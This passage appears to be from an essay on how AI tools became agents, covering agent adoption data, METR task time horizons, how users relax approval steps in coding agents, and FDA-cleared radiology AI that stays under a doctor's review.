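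Addison's assessment was reasonable for the models of early 2023, but agents then spread quickly. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, published in February, described them as increasingly common across industries. In *How are AI agents used?*, Stein (2026) examined 177,436 publicly available programs that give agents access to data or let them act. He sorted them into perception tools, which read data, reasoning tools, which analyse it, and action tools, which change something, for example by editing a file or steering a drone. Action tools grew from 27% of use in November 2024 to 65% in February 2026. Stein estimated use from downloads and could not observe whether agents actually called the tools. Software development accounted for 90% of the downloads, so the figures are weak evidence about other work.

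The length of tasks that AI can complete has also grown. METR measures a task's length by how long it takes a human expert, and a model's "time horizon" is the task length at which it is predicted to succeed half the time. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains that this horizon measures task difficulty, not how long an agent works unattended. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) reports a horizon of about five hours for Claude Opus 4.5 and about 12 hours for Opus 4.6, released two and a half months later. The Opus 4.6 estimate was very uncertain, ranging from 5.3 to 66 hours.

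METR added longer and more open-ended tasks for its November update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) reports that the best models can finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that the length of task they can finish doubles roughly every 3.6 months. Models did worse on tasks that require judgement. *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (Newsroom America, 2026) says that METR's staff found none of the evaluations designed by AI models useful. In work of this kind, a person working with the software still contributes something it lacks, unlike in advanced chess.

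### How people use the approval step

Karnofsky was right that developers could offer a tool version of a capable system. Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, requires the user's approval before each action by default, so a user who keeps that setting has something close to the tool Karnofsky described.

Many users turn the approval setting off. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) found that people with fewer than 50 sessions let the agent run without approvals in about 20% of sessions, rising to more than 40% by 750 sessions. Experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for new users. They seem to have moved from approving each action to watching the agent and interrupting it, which is closer to Drexler's monitoring than to no oversight.

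The change is consistent with Branwen's argument about delay. On Anthropic's programming interface, which other companies use to build products, people had some involvement in 87% of the actions on the simplest tasks but only 67% on complex ones, where approving every step takes longer. Overall, 73% of actions appeared to have a person in the loop and only 0.8% appeared irreversible. A Claude model made these classifications, which cover only Anthropic's products up to early 2026. According to a later Anthropic report, the share of projects on the code-sharing site GitHub with signs of coding agents has more than doubled since late 2025.

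*Defining AI Agents* (2026) describes a five-level scale on which a "tool" automates small parts of a task that a person controls, and an "agent", at the top, is fully autonomous. It notes that most products called agents do not reach the top level. Developers have mostly built systems that people can use at several levels, often by changing a setting.

### Perception systems that are still tools

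Medical imaging is the clearest case of specialised perception software that has spread without turning into agents. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has authorised about 1,600 medical devices that use AI, more of them in radiology than in any other field (Mesko, 2026, *The Current State Of FDA-Approved AI-Enabled Medical Devices*). Diagnostic Imaging's *Radiology Roundup of FDA News* (2026) describes new software that uses a breast scan to predict the risk of cancer over up to five years. Deciding what to do about that risk is a separate step.

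Captioning has reached radiology too. In November, *Harrison.ai Receives FDA Breakthrough Device Designation* (2026) announced that software that drafts radiology reports had received this designation, which does not authorise its sale. For now, someone else is still responsible for the final report. If the software wrote a draft in seconds and a radiologist then spent five minutes checking it, the check would take nearly all the time. Amdahl's law therefore applies here as much as in trading, and better drafts will increase the pressure to skip the check.

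Regulation probably helps resist that pressure. Mesko says most of the devices went through a streamlined regulatory route for products similar to ones already on the market. A company that wanted its scanner software to order treatment by itself would find it harder to claim that similarity. Doctors' legal responsibility for their patients may also help.

Another reason may be that hardly anyone measures these devices by their results. Lunde (2026), in *1,357 AI medical devices cleared, 3 actually tested on patient outcomes*, found that researchers had tested only three of the devices on outcomes such as death, illness or return to hospital. This leaves a serious gap in the evidence that the devices help patients. It also leaves developers with little outcome data for training or selecting the software, so the software has had little opportunity to adapt to its effects on people. Testing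 more devices on outcomes would be good for patients, but developers would then have to decide whether to use the results only to check the software or also to train it.

An agent can also replace the person who reads a perception system's output without any change to the system itself. Stein's perception tools are programs that agents call to get information. A hospital could connect a scan classifier to an agent that books appointments and orders further tests, and the classifier would return the same probabilities as before. Its developer could still truthfully call it a tool, although no doctor would see those probabilities before the agent acted on them.
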